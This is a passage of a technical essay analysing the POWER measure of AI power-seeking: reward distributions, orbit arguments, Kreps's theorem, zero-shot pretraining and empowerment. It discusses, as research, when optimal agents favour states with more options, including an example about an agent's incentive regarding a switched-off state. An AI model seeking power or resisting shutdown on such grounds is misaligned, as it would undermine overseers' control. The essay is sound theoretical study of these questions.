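| Bonus of 0.3 for A | 0.8 | 2/3 | 3/4 | No |
| Shared draw for C's end states | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | Yes |

Partial sharing can also reverse the order. If C's end states share a draw with probability q and otherwise have independent rewards, C's POWER is 3/4 − q/4, which is below B's when q is above 1/3.

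### How training data affect POWER

White noise and the Dirichlet prior can also reverse the order of B and C. Under white noise, A has POWER 0, since its single reward averages 0. If all five end states are equally common in the data, C has 1.5 times as much POWER as B. But rarer states typically have rewards of greater magnitude, so B has more POWER than C if each of C's end states is more than 2.25 times as common as each of B's. B's two rewards then vary so widely that the better one is usually large.

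Under a smooth prior such as the Dirichlet prior, POWER depends on how different the reachable states are, as well as on how many there are. Suppose all five end states have equally variable rewards, B's two are independent, and each pair of C's has correlation c. The correlation multiplies C's POWER by √(1 − c), which cancels its advantage over B when c = 5/9. A designer may want this, since an agent that can reach two very different places may be better prepared than one that can reach three nearly identical ones.

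When goals come from a dataset, the method of collecting the data can matter more than the environment. Suppose a program explores the small environment by choosing available actions at random. On each run, it records every state it visits once, and it returns to the start after reaching a permanent state. On average, the start state makes up 3/8 of the records, A, B and C make up 1/8 each, each of B's end states makes up 1/16, and each of C's makes up 1/24.

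If a goal from these records has a reward of 1, A, B and C all have the same POWER, since 1/8, 2/16 and 3/24 are equal. The program went to A, B and C equally often, and extra end states only split the same number of visits into smaller shares. An agent prepared for goals from these records would gain no POWER from C's extra options.

Dividing each goal's reward by its frequency restores the difference. A, B and C then have POWER 1, 2 and 3, nine times their values under uniform goals. This works in any finite environment in which every state occurs in the data, because a rarer goal's larger reward cancels its smaller chance of being chosen. The resulting D can fail the options test and still rank states as uniform goals do, so passing the test is sufficient for this ranking but not necessary.

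### What "for most distributions" means

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* deals with this dependence on D by comparing POWER across all the distributions that result from swapping rewards between states. The paper calls this set the orbit of D. For example, if D always gives a reward of 1 to A and 0 to every other state, its orbit contains nine distributions, one for each state that could have the reward of 1.

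One state has at least as much POWER as another "for most distributions" if, in every orbit, at least as many distributions give it strictly more POWER than the other state as give it strictly less. The paper proves that this holds whenever the first state's available futures contain a copy of the second's, meaning that some way of swapping states in pairs turns every possibly optimal list of discounted visits from the second state into a list available from the first.

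To apply the proof to B and C, we swap B with C, and each of B's two end states with one of C's, leaving C's third end state alone. If some D gives B more POWER than C, swapping the rewards in the same way gives C more POWER than B. C can now do at least as well as B could before, because it has B's old rewards and one more option. B can do no better than C could before, because it has only two of C's old rewards to choose from. So every distribution that favours B has a partner in its orbit that favours C, and different distributions have different partners.

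C has more POWER than B under three of the nine single-goal distributions, B has more under two, and they tie under four. So "most" doesn't have to mean a majority of the orbit, because ties can make up a large part of it.

The orbit of the distribution with one shared draw has 84 members, one for each way of choosing which three of the nine states share a reward. C has more POWER than B in 65 of them, they tie in 18, and B has more in one, the distribution we started with. If D passes the options test, its orbit has only one member, so there can be no exceptions and C can never have less POWER than B.

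The result applies to pairs of states. It can show that state A has no more POWER than B for most distributions, and that B has no more than C for most distributions. But these may be different distributions, so the three states need not be in that order for most distributions.

It also doesn't show which member of an orbit a designer will use. Counting members weights them equally, but the paper notes that people may be more likely to specify some than others. Most of the 84 distributions link the rewards of states that have nothing in common, such as the start state, A and one of C's end states. A designer who knows that C's end states are three similar rooms has a good reason to choose the one exception.

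Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, criticizes this "designer neutrality". He argues that we want to know what will happen given the choices people will make, while the theorems describe what might happen if designers used no judgment. The 2021 paper concedes that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suggests that it may still be hard to avoid the members of an orbit that encourage bad power-seeking. Thorstad replies that this difficulty needs a separate argument.

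His objection is a strong one against using the count to predict what future systems will do. We can often avoid the problem for a particular readiness objective, because the developers have written D into their training code. We can then calculate POWER under D directly, without knowing what most permutations of D would imply.

The tasks that arrive later may still come from another distribution. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* describes methods that train on random rewards and rely on their variety to cover later tasks. If such a method trains with independent rewards in the small environment, POWER is highest in C. But if the later tasks all give C's end states the same reward, the trained agent enters C when it would have been better off in B. Readiness equals POWER only when both use the same D.

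### Reward scale

Multiplying every reward in D by the same positive number multiplies every state's POWER by that number, and adding the same amount to every reward adds that amount to every state's POWER. Neither change affects how states rank by POWER. Multiplying only some of the reward functions can change the ranking, because POWER is an average, which a few large values can dominate.

Suppose the goal in 99% of tasks is one of C's end states, with a reward of 1, and the goal in the other 1% is A, with a reward of 200. C then has POWER 0.99 and A has POWER 2, so an agent waiting for its task should accept being switched off (A), although this makes it useless for 99 tasks out of 100. If the reward for A were 1, A's POWER would be 0.01.

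Multiplying a whole reward function by a positive number leaves the same policies optimal, so the larger reward does not change what an agent should do once it knows its task. The probability that an action is optimal therefore does not depend on the scale of the rewards, but POWER does. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* makes a related distinction, linking the probability of being optimal to median value and POWER to mean value.

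A designer could put all tasks on one scale in more than one way. Suppose one task gives a reward of 1 in A, while another, equally likely, gives a reward of 1 in each of C's three end states. If every task's largest reward must be 1, A and C both have POWER 1/2. If every task's rewards must add up to 1, C's POWER falls to 1/6. Neither rule is obviously right. The choice depends on how much the designer cares about each task, and that cannot be determined from the environment.

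Ollivier's distributions scale a state's reward by how rare the state is in the records. A state that makes up one in 10,000 of the records has a reward of 10,000 when it is the goal, and its reward has a variance of 10,000 under white noise. In an exact average, the goal's low probability cancels its high reward, but an average over a limited sample of tasks may depend heavily on whether the sample includes such a goal.

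One alternative is to penalize the variance of the agent's return across tasks. Ollivier shows that, under white noise, this penalizes policies that concentrate their time in a few states. If all states are equally common in the data, the variance of a fixed policy's return is proportional to the sum of d(s)², which Pratticò and colleagues minimize to achieve coverage. Their coverage policy is therefore the one whose return varies least across white-noise tasks. Minimizing this variance is a different aim from maximizing POWER, because every fixed policy has an average return of 0 under white noise.

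### Kreps's theorem on flexibility

POWER is very sensitive to D, and a result in economics implies that it rules out few preferences over options if we are free to choose D afterwards. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers someone who chooses a menu now and will pick one object from it later. For example, a person choosing a restaurant for tomorrow may not yet know what they will want to eat.

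Kreps takes a complete and consistent ranking of all the menus that one can make from a finite set of objects. He imposes two axioms:

1. A menu is at least as good as any menu contained in it.
2. If adding some objects to a menu makes it no better, then adding them to a larger menu that contains it makes that menu no better either.

The first axiom expresses the preference for flexibility. The second excludes objects that become useful only in combination, which makes sense if the person will take only one object. For example, adding a right shoe to the menu should not make a left shoe valuable.

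The theorem states that a ranking satisfies both axioms exactly when some finite list of utility functions u₁, …, uₖ reproduces it through the score

score of menu M = Σᵢ max over z in M of uᵢ(z)

We can read each uᵢ as a possible future taste. For each taste, the person picks the best object on the menu, and the score adds up the utilities of these picks. Dividing the score by k gives the average over k equally likely tastes and leaves the ranking unchanged. Nehring (1999), who gives a simpler proof of the theorem, calls such an average expected indirect utility. It has the same form as average optimal value.

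Kreps's theorem applies directly to the small environment if the objects are permanent end states and the agent chooses one as soon as it learns its reward. POWER is then the reward of the best end state on the agent's menu, averaged over the reward distribution D. Any ranking of menus that satisfies Kreps's axioms is therefore a ranking by POWER under some D. In longer tasks, the objects would be lists of discounted state visits. The utilities would count as reward functions only if they were weighted sums of those visits, and Kreps's theorem does not ensure that they are.

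More than one D can produce the same ranking. Take two end states, x and y, and suppose an agent values them equally but prefers having both available. One D gives either x or y a reward of 1 with equal probability, so x alone scores 1/2, y alone scores 1/2, and both together score 1. Another gives x a reward of 10 with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives y a reward of 10/9. The scores are now 1, 1 and 2, which give the same ranking, because a rare task with a large reward can contribute as much to a score as a common task with a small one.

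Later work shows how much more one must observe to tell such cases apart. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended the choices to menus of lotteries and found that these determine an essentially unique set of possible future preferences. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, notes that existing representations could not separate a person's possible tastes from their beliefs about how likely each taste was. Ahn and Sarver (2013) combine choices among menus with the choices people later make from them. If the person correctly anticipates those later choices, the two kinds of choice together determine the probabilities of the tastes and the sizes of the utilities.

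Kreps's axioms do exclude some behaviour. Suppose a permanent state X is also one of the options at another state, where the agent could choose it as soon as it learns its reward. No D makes X alone rank strictly above that larger menu. An agent that strictly prefers the smaller menu is paying to give up options, and a preference of this kind cannot come from maximizing POWER over menus. (Dekel and colleagues do allow for it, as a desire for commitment.)

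Without that, the claim that a pretrained agent behaves as if it maximized POWER for some D is very weak, because we could find a suitable D for almost any agent that values flexibility. The claim becomes informative if the designer fixes D before observing the agent. With uniform goals over the nine states and a task that arrives after one step, a well-prepared agent must enter C. If it enters A instead, the claim is false, even though adding a large enough bonus for A would make the same behaviour look like seeking POWER.

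## Checking whether pretraining changes the agent's position or only its skill

Moving to C prepares an agent for its task only if the agent will still be in C when the task arrives. But many pretraining methods train the agent in a simulator or on recorded data, and the designer then places it in a start state, so the agent keeps what it has learned but not the position it reached.

Pretraining can then help the agent attain the average optimal value of its start state, but it can't raise that value. With γ = 0.9 and independent uniform rewards, an agent that ignores its reward function gets an average discounted return of 5 in B or C. Training can increase this to 6.5 in B or 7.25 in C. A trained agent in B can therefore do better than an untrained agent in C, even though C has more POWER.

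### The zero-shot loss

Ollivier writes out the quantity on which researchers usually test zero-shot agents. After pretraining, the agent receives a summary z = Φ(R) of its reward function, such as a short list of numbers, and runs π_z, the policy it has learned for that summary. The loss is minus the average return:

loss(Φ, π) = −E[V(s₀, π_z, R)], where z = Φ(R)

The average runs over reward functions R drawn from the designer's chosen D and start states s₀ drawn from a distribution ρ₀.

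No policy can return more than V*(s₀) for a given reward function and start state, so the average return is at most the average optimal value of the start states. The two are equal when the summary is unlimited, because the agent can then receive the whole reward function, Φ(R) = R, and π_z can be an optimal policy for it. Ollivier notes that the problem is then easy in theory, since one could compute an optimal policy for every reward function in advance.

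We can therefore split the agent's score into two parts:

average return = average optimal value of the start states − average shortfall

The first part depends only on D, ρ₀, the transition rule and the discount factor. If the designer fixes all four, training can reduce the shortfall to zero but can't change the first part or the POWER of the start states. The agent learns its reward function at step 0, so it never uses a waiting policy that could take it somewhere better. It may still learn to move from the start state to C when its reward function makes that the best route, but the average optimal value of the start state already includes the value of that move.

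*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* bounds the shortfall from optimal value by the sum of three errors, which come from an imperfect search for the policy, an imperfect representation of the reward function, and imperfect learning. In a test on a grid of 104 states, the methods had similar total errors and differed mainly in which kind of error they made.

### Guarantees that hold for every reward

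A good average can hide failures on some tasks. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter goal. An agent explores an unknown environment for a number of episodes, each H steps long, without seeing any rewards. It then stops exploring and receives a reward function, possibly one designed to be difficult. Using only the data it collected, the agent must compute a policy whose expected return, averaged over start states, is within ε of the best possible. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are not discounted, so returns lie between 0 and H.

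For each state and step, their algorithm sets an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that step. It uses this reward to learn policies that reach the state as often as possible. It then runs policies picked at random from those it has learned, and estimates the transition probabilities from the recorded results. Once the real reward function is given, any standard planning method can use these estimates. The algorithm can ignore states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, because they hardly affect the return.

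With high probability, the resulting guarantee holds for all reward functions at once, so it also holds for any average over them. If π_R is the policy that the agent computes for R, then

E[V*(s₁) − V(s₁, π_R, R)] ≤ ε for every R

implies that the average shortfall over D is at most ε, for every D whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The designer doesn't have to choose D before the agent explores. The reverse implication fails, since an average shortfall of 0.01 could mean that the agent falls short by 1 on one task in a hundred.

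This is a strong guarantee of skill, but it involves no change of position. The environment draws the start state of each exploration episode from the same distribution, and the guarantee averages over that distribution. The agent comes within ε of the average optimal value of those start states, and exploration does not change that average.

Good exploration can even involve moving to states with little POWER. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) describes an ideal exploration policy. It maximizes the sum, over all states, actions and steps, of the logarithm of the probability that the agent is in that state and takes that action at that step, so it avoids leaving any action almost untried. If each episode in the small environment consists of two moves, and we count only the available actions (in A, the agent can only stay), the ideal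 policy enters A in 2/9 of episodes, B in 3/9 and C in 4/9. An agent that maximized its POWER after the first move would always enter C. The exploring agent sometimes enters A, the switched-off state, because some reward function might make A the best place to be, and because the next episode begins back at the start.

Preparing an agent for every reward takes a lot of data. For n states and a actions, Jin and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of H⁵n²a/ε² episodes, leaving out logarithms and smaller terms. Ménard and colleagues reduced this to H³n²a/ε² in 2021. Ridel and Cohen prove that no algorithm can improve on this order when transition probabilities may differ from step to step. If the reward function comes from a predetermined list of moderate size, the number of episodes falls by a factor of n, to H³na/ε². *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives H³na·log(M)/ε²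 for M reward functions, so going from a thousand reward functions to a million about doubles the number of episodes.

The extra factor of n arises because a reward could be anywhere, so the agent needs to know how likely each action is to lead to each possible next state. For a few known reward functions, it only needs to know how good each action is for each of them. These bounds apply to environments whose states we can list. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies the same two phases, exploration and then planning, for methods that generalize between similar states.

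### What a limited summary costs

In a large environment, an agent can't take a complete reward function as its input. Φ has to compress it, so some different reward functions get the same summary. Ollivier proves that the best policy for a given summary is the optimal policy for the mean of the reward functions sharing it, weighted by their probabilities under D. The argument is the same as for an agent that never learns its reward, applied separately to each group of reward functions that share a summary.

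Suppose an agent starts in C, and one of C's three end states is the goal, each equally likely. If the summary identifies the goal, the agent always succeeds. Now let two of the goals share a summary. The mean reward for that summary is 1/2 in each of the two states and 0 in the third, so the agent can do no better than pick one of the two, and it will be right half the time. Its overall chance of success is

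1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 2/3

If all three goals share a summary, the chance falls to 1/3. C's POWER is 1 in every case because POWER is calculated using the best policy for each reward function.

A limited summary also reduces the benefit of a better position. An agent that can receive only k different summaries has only k policies to choose from. With independent uniform rewards, each policy takes an agent in B or C to one end state, so k policies give it the best of at most k draws. The table shows the highest average reward per future step that it can get:

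| Number of different summaries | Starting in A | Starting in B | Starting in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 or more | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The first row shows the agent that never learns its reward, and the last row shows POWER. An agent with only two summaries does no better in C than in B, because it can't use the third end state. Even if its position could change, an objective that measured its actual performance would give it no reason to seek C's extra POWER.

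### White noise and the skill method VISR

Successor-feature methods summarize a reward function by its regression weights. If φ(s) is the list of features of state s, the summary z is the list of weights that brings the weighted sum φ(s)ᵀz closest to the reward function over the recorded states. Under white noise, acting on this approximation is best because the part of the reward function that the features don't capture is independent of z and averages zero. The mean of all the reward functions with summary z is therefore φ(s)ᵀz.

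Ollivier's Theorem 6 puts these facts together:

loss = −(1/(1 − γ)) · E[φ(s)ᵀz]

Here z comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance M⁻¹, where M contains the average products of pairs of features over the recorded states. The state s comes from the discounted visits of π_z. The loss no longer contains the original reward function, so a program can minimize it without sampling any reward functions. The program draws a z, improves π_z for the reward φ(s)ᵀz, then adjusts the features to increase φ(s)ᵀz in the states that the policy visits. The theorem extends to other normal priors, such as the Dirichlet prior, if the regression uses a measure of closeness that matches the prior.

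VISR, a method designed for another purpose, comes very close to this procedure. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (Hansen, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a way to learn skills by training policies that are easy to tell apart. VISR draws a random task vector z and runs the policy π_z, while a second network, the discriminator, is trained to infer z from the states the policy visits. The discriminator uses a von Mises–Fisher distribution, so the log-probability of z given a state is φ(s)ᵀz, up to a constant, and φ(s)ᵀz is also the policy's reward. Training therefore adjusts both the policy and the features to increase φ(s)ᵀz in the states that π_z visits, as it does under Ollivier's loss.

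The two methods differ in how they normalize the features and task vectors. VISR gives every φ(s) and every z a length of 1 and makes all directions of z equally likely. Without fixed lengths, the program could change the loss just by rescaling the features. In Ollivier's version, doubling all the features halves the typical size of z and leaves φ(s)ᵀz unchanged, so the features don't need a fixed length.

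The two losses still differ when the lengths are fixed at 1. Suppose 90% of recorded states have features (1, 0) and the other 10% have features (0, 1). In Ollivier's loss, the first component of z has variance 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and the second has variance 1/0.1, or 10, because white noise gives rare states more variable rewards. VISR treats both components alike, so it gives less weight than white noise would to tasks with large rewards or penalties in the rare states.

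Apart from this difference, VISR trains for average performance under white noise, which is a readiness objective with a known D. The score is again an average return from start states. Hansen and colleagues assume that interaction before the reward arrives carries no penalty, so nothing the agent collects while waiting counts toward the score. They let agents play each of 57 Atari games for 250 million steps without rewards, then for 100,000 steps with rewards. VISR reached human-level performance on 12 games.

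Minimizing the loss exactly can still produce a very limited agent. Ollivier analyses a summary with a single feature in an environment where the agent can go directly to any state. Under any normal prior, the best feature is nonzero in just two states. The agent compares the rewards there, goes to the better one and ignores the rest of the environment. In C, with white noise and equally common end states, such an agent would use only two of the three end states and attain two-thirds of C's POWER. A second feature would let it attain all of C's POWER, since two differences between rewards determine which of three is largest. Ollivier suggests combining different priors to avoid such narrow features, but says it is unclear how far this would help.

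### Starting the task where pretraining ended

Now suppose the task begins in the state where pretraining ended. If we call this state sₜ and count the return from there, the score becomes

average return = E[average optimal value of sₜ] − average shortfall

The pretraining policy now affects the first part as well as the second. An objective based on this score rewards the policy for the average optimal value of its final state, so the agent can improve its score by moving to a state where that average is higher. This is the delayed-specification game with no rewards during the wait, and it favours the final state with the most POWER as long as differences in mean reward don't affect the choice.

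Suppose γ = 0.9, rewards are independent and uniform, and pretraining in the small environment lasts one step. Choosing A, B or C at random gives an average optimal value of (5 + 6.5 + 7.25)/3 = 6.25, while choosing C gives 7.25. If pretraining lasts two steps, the agent ends in a permanent state whatever it does, and the average optimal value is 5. If the agent were reset to the start state before each task, none of these choices would affect the first part of the score.

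These figures assume that the agent knows how the environment works. An agent that doesn't know which action leads to which of C's end states has to choose at random and averages 5. It can try an action to find out where it leads, but it then has to stay there, so it gains nothing by exploring in a single run without resets. To benefit from being in C, it must have learned about the end states in another way, such as from recorded data, a simulator or earlier runs.

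*Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (2023) formalizes training in which each episode starts in the last state of the one before, unless something forces a reset. The agent has a reward to pursue, but it must also plan beyond the current episode to avoid states that would force a reset. As in reward-free pretraining without a reset, the agent's position at the end of an episode matters because it starts from there next.

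Even without a reset, an agent that pursues coverage chooses its actions for coverage, and its final state is a side effect. Training favours high-POWER final states only if the later return influences updates to the pretraining policy, or if the objective includes an estimate of average optimal value. Developers could do the first by repeatedly running pretraining followed by a task, and updating the pretraining policy on the final return.

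A reset may also be incomplete. Suppose developers return a robot to its charging station before every task but leave open any doors it opened during pretraining. The state of the environment includes the doors, so the robot starts its tasks from a different state, probably one with a higher average optimal value. We therefore have to check where the agent starts and whether any changes to the environment carry over before deciding whether pretraining can raise average optimal value.

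### Start states and rewards in current agents

In most of the recent zero-shot literature, the agent has no way to improve its position before a task. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* includes training on a fixed dataset in its problem definition, so the agent doesn't act during pretraining. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines a behavioural foundation model, the usual name for a large zero-shot agent, as an agent trained on transitions from a single fixed MDP. The objective in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* averages over a fixed distribution of start states.

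When designers have no distribution of start states, they often use the recorded states instead. Ollivier does this by default, and so does a method called Proto Successor Measure. The average optimal value in the loss then depends on which states the records contain. If half the records are of B and half of C, the average is 6.875. It would rise to 7.25 if later records contained only C. That increase would come from the change in the records, since the designer could still start every task in B.

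Some agents do collect their own data. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy for a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in thousands of parallel simulations, then ran it on the real robot. During training, the program draws a task vector z and states from stored experience, and updates the policy towards actions with higher value for z. That value takes account of where an action leads, but only for the task z, so training does not favour reaching a state from which the policy could do well at other tasks. As with the offline methods, the policy is trained to do each task well from whatever state the robot is in.

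BFM-Zero's objective also includes a term that rewards movements resembling recorded human motion and another that penalizes unsafe or physically impractical behaviour, such as pushing a joint to its limit. Its training therefore does not aim purely at the average optimal value, and the robot may avoid positions or movements that would help with some tasks.

The training rewards also vary between methods:

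- Goal-conditioned methods reward the agent for reaching particular states.
- Hilbert representations arrange states in a learned space where distance reflects travel time, and reward movement in a chosen direction.
- Functional Reward Encoding mixes goals, linear reward functions and random neural networks.
- BFM-Zero uses weighted sums of learned features, with weights from what Li and colleagues describe only as an "arbitrary distribution".

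Each choice gives a different D, and so a different average optimal value for the agent to attain.

Current agents fall well short on some tasks. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) presents an earlier simulated humanoid that struggles with tasks unlike its motion-capture data, such as movements on the ground. It senses only its own body, so it can't do tasks that involve navigation or handling objects. Part of the shortfall comes from how the summary, z, is chosen. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the usual regression chooses the z that most closely approximates the reward function, and this z does not always select the best policy the agent has learned. Better ways of choosing z could therefore improve performance without further pretraining.

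The skill is also tied to one environment. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that behavioural foundation models adapt to new reward functions in the environment they trained in, but fail to adapt to other environments. If a designer moved such an agent to an environment with more options, the average optimal value available to it would rise, but the agent might perform worse than before.

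Finally, these methods assume that the agent learns its reward function before it acts. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* drops this assumption and has the agent discover rewards by trying things in the environment, as it would have to if they came directly from a user. Even a perfectly skilled agent may then fall short of the average optimal value. In C, with three equally likely goals, an agent with a single attempt succeeds a third of the time. If it returns to C after every failure, it fails once on average, and at most twice, before finding the goal.

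## Comparing empowerment and skill discovery with average optimal value

Every readiness objective discussed so far averages over rewards, but other pretraining methods use no task reward. Some have the agent look for situations where its actions strongly affect what happens next, and others have it learn many behaviours with distinguishable results. Both aims sound like seeking POWER, so we need to check whether they rank an agent's positions the same way average optimal value does.

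### Empowerment as channel capacity

In information theory, a channel is anything that turns a chosen input into an output, possibly with some randomness, as a noisy telephone line does. Empowerment treats the environment as a channel, with the agent's actions as the input and a future state as the output. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) traces the measure to a 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv.

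Suppose the agent picks its actions at random, with some fixed probabilities. The mutual information between action and future state measures how much an observer who sees the state learns about the action:

I(action; state) = average of log₂ [P(state | action) / P(state)]

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel, which is the largest mutual information that any choice of action probabilities can produce. It is measured in bits, and an agent that can pick either of two outcomes with certainty has one bit of empowerment.

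If each action has only one possible result, the agent reaches this maximum by making all its reachable outcomes equally likely, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of those outcomes. Under uniform goal rewards, POWER in A, B and C is the fraction of the nine states that the agent can reach and stay in.

| State | Outcomes | Empowerment (bits) | POWER under uniform goals |
|---|---|---|---|
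| A | 1 | 0 | 1/9 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2/9 |
| C | 3 | 1.585 | 3/9 |

The logarithm of a larger number is larger, so the two measures rank the states alike. They can still rank actions with random results differently. An action that leads to A or C with equal probability has an expected POWER of 2/9, the same as going to B. Its expected empowerment is 0.79 bits, compared with 1 bit for B, because the logarithm makes empowerment fall more from B to A than it rises from B to C.

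Empowerment also requires a horizon, the number of steps after which we look at the state. With a horizon of one step, the start state has three possible outcomes and ties with C. With two steps, it has six, which gives an empowerment of 2.585 bits. POWER uses the discount factor γ instead of a horizon. Under uniform goals, the start state has POWER (1 + γ)/3, which is above C's 1/3 for every positive γ.

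### When actions have uncertain results

The agreement can fail when outcomes are partly random. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two positions. In the reliable position, it can bring about either of two outcomes with certainty, but never the other two. In the broad position, it can aim at any of the four, reaching its target with probability 0.55 and each of the other three with probability 0.15.

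If each outcome is equally likely to be the goal, an agent that knows its goal succeeds half the time in the reliable position and 55% of the time in the broad one. But the broad position has much less empowerment. Making all four outcomes equally likely gives the maximum, which is

2 − [0.55 · log₂(1/0.55) + 0.45 · log₂(1/0.15)] ≈ 0.29 bits

Which position has the higher average optimal value depends on the reward distribution D. Suppose the agent stays in whichever outcome it gets, and the four outcomes have independent uniform rewards. In the reliable position, it gets the better of two outcomes, which averages 2/3. In the broad position, it aims for the best of four, which averages 4/5, but it often misses, so its average reward is 0.62.

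| | Reliable position | Broad position |
|---|---|---|
| Average goal success | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Average reward, independent uniform rewards | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The three measures differ in how high the broad position's chance of hitting its target must be for it to become the better position. The threshold is 0.5 under uniform goals, 2/3 under independent uniform rewards, and about 0.81 by empowerment.

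### Maximal leakage

Average goal success has its own counterpart in information theory. If there are n possible outcomes, it equals

(1/n) · Σ over outcomes y of [max over actions a of P(y | a)]

This sum of best reach probabilities appears in Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, who study what an eavesdropper can learn from a side channel, such as the timing of someone's keystrokes. They define maximal leakage as the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the output can raise the chance of guessing any secret that depends on the input. They prove that this equals the logarithm of the sum, so

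average goal success = 2^(maximal leakage) / n

In the broad position, seeing the outcome raises an observer's chance of guessing which of four actions the agent took from 0.25 to 0.55, a factor of 2.2, or 1.14 bits. In the reliable position, there are two possible actions, and seeing the outcome raises the chance from 0.5 to 1, a factor of 2, or 1 bit. Maximal leakage therefore ranks the broad position higher, as average goal success does. For tasks with several steps, the inputs have to be whole policies and the output has to be the state at a fixed later step.

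Issa and colleagues explain that capacity concerns messages that a receiver can reconstruct reliably, whereas leakage concerns any improvement in a single guess. Leakage therefore fits an agent with one attempt at its goal. Capacity is never larger than maximal leakage, and when each action has only one possible result, both equal the logarithm of the number of outcomes. Average goal success is therefore at least 2^(empowerment)/n. This lower bound is exactly 0.5 in the reliable position and 0.31 in the broad one, where the true figure is 0.55.

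However, empowerment gives no useful upper limit on maximal leakage. Suppose an agent aims at one of two outcomes and gets the one it aims at 51% of the time. Its maximal leakage is about 0.029 bits, while its empowerment, the channel capacity, is about 0.0003 bits, roughly a hundredth as much. The ratio of leakage to empowerment grows without bound as the success rate falls towards 50%.

Maximal leakage also limits how much an agent gains from knowing its reward function. If rewards under D are non-negative and have the same mean in every outcome, an agent that knows its reward function earns on average at most 2^(maximal leakage) times as much as one that doesn't. This follows from averaging over D, because for any reward function the best action earns at most the sum, over outcomes, of each reward times the highest probability with which any action reaches that outcome. Uniform goals reach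 this limit. In the broad position, knowing the goal raises the probability of success from 0.25 to 0.55. Under independent uniform rewards, knowing the reward function raises the average reward only from 0.5 to 0.62.

### The capability measure of Heitzig and Potham

Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power, from 2026, also starts from goals. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues present it, a person's capability for a goal is the probability that they reach it if they pursue it, reduced for delay if the discount factor is below 1. Individual power combines the capabilities C(s, g) for all candidate goals g:

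individual power of s = log₂ Σ over g of C(s, g)^ζ

If ζ = 1, there is no discounting, and the person always pursues goals optimally, this measure equals the logarithm of the product of n and average goal success. In a one-step environment, it is therefore maximal leakage, and it ranks positions in the same order as average optimal value does under uniform goals.

Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be greater than 1 because they take as an axiom that reliable success is preferable to uncertain success. In our example, with ζ = 2, the reliable position still has 1 bit and the broad one has 0.28 bits. The broad position ranks higher only when ζ is below about 1.16.

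Capability depends on how a person would actually pursue each goal, whereas POWER assumes the best policy for every reward. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* defines a version of POWER that uses the policy an agent would actually choose. In its example, the left-hand state leads to two end states that random exploration soon finds. The right-hand state leads to three, but two of them each require one specific action out of an astronomically large number. The right-hand state has more POWER, but an agent that has explored at random for a while can do more from the left-hand one.

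### What empowerment misses about timing

In another appendix, Turner and colleagues compare POWER with empowerment and object that empowerment's horizon is an arbitrary choice that can change the answer. In one of their environments, a state's empowerment keeps alternating between odd and even horizons, so it has no long-run value, whereas POWER always converges as γ approaches 1.

Their other objection is that counting the states reachable at a single step doesn't capture how choices combine. For example, an agent might pass through one of two rooms and then stay in one of two end states. In a fixed environment, each room leads to a different end state, while in a free environment, the agent can reach either end state from either room. After one or more steps, the agent can be in either of two places, so its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon in both environments. But only the free environment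 lets it choose the better room and the better end state separately. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is 0.667 in the free environment and 0.617 in the fixed one.

POWER is also the same in both environments when goals are uniform, with each reward function rewarding only one state, because the agent never needs to combine a good room with a good end state. The objection is therefore partly about the choice of D, since average optimal value reflects this kind of control only if some reward functions value more than one state.

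Turner and colleagues suggest repairing empowerment by measuring the capacity from actions to whole trajectories. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues adopt a definition of this kind that also lets the agent react to what it sees along the way. Under this definition, empowerment is 1 bit in the fixed environment and 2 bits in the free one. It is now measured in bits per task, and noise still affects capacity more strongly than it affects goal success.

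### From reaching goals to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study a robot that is meant to help a person whose goal it doesn't know. They connect capability with empowerment through goal revelation, the mutual information between the person's goal and the resulting trajectory. With N equally likely goals, it is at most log₂ N bits. They prove a chain of bounds:

floor from goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment

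The floor comes from imagining an observer who sees the trajectory and guesses that the person wanted whichever goal it achieved. If people achieve their goals often, this observer is often right, so the trajectory must carry information about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result, turns the error rate into bits. Suppose that no trajectory can satisfy two goals and that p is 2^(individual power)/N, which equals average goal success when ζ = 1 and there is no discounting. Then the floor is

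log₂ N − h(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(N − 1)

where h(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability p. If p is below 1/N, the floor is 0.

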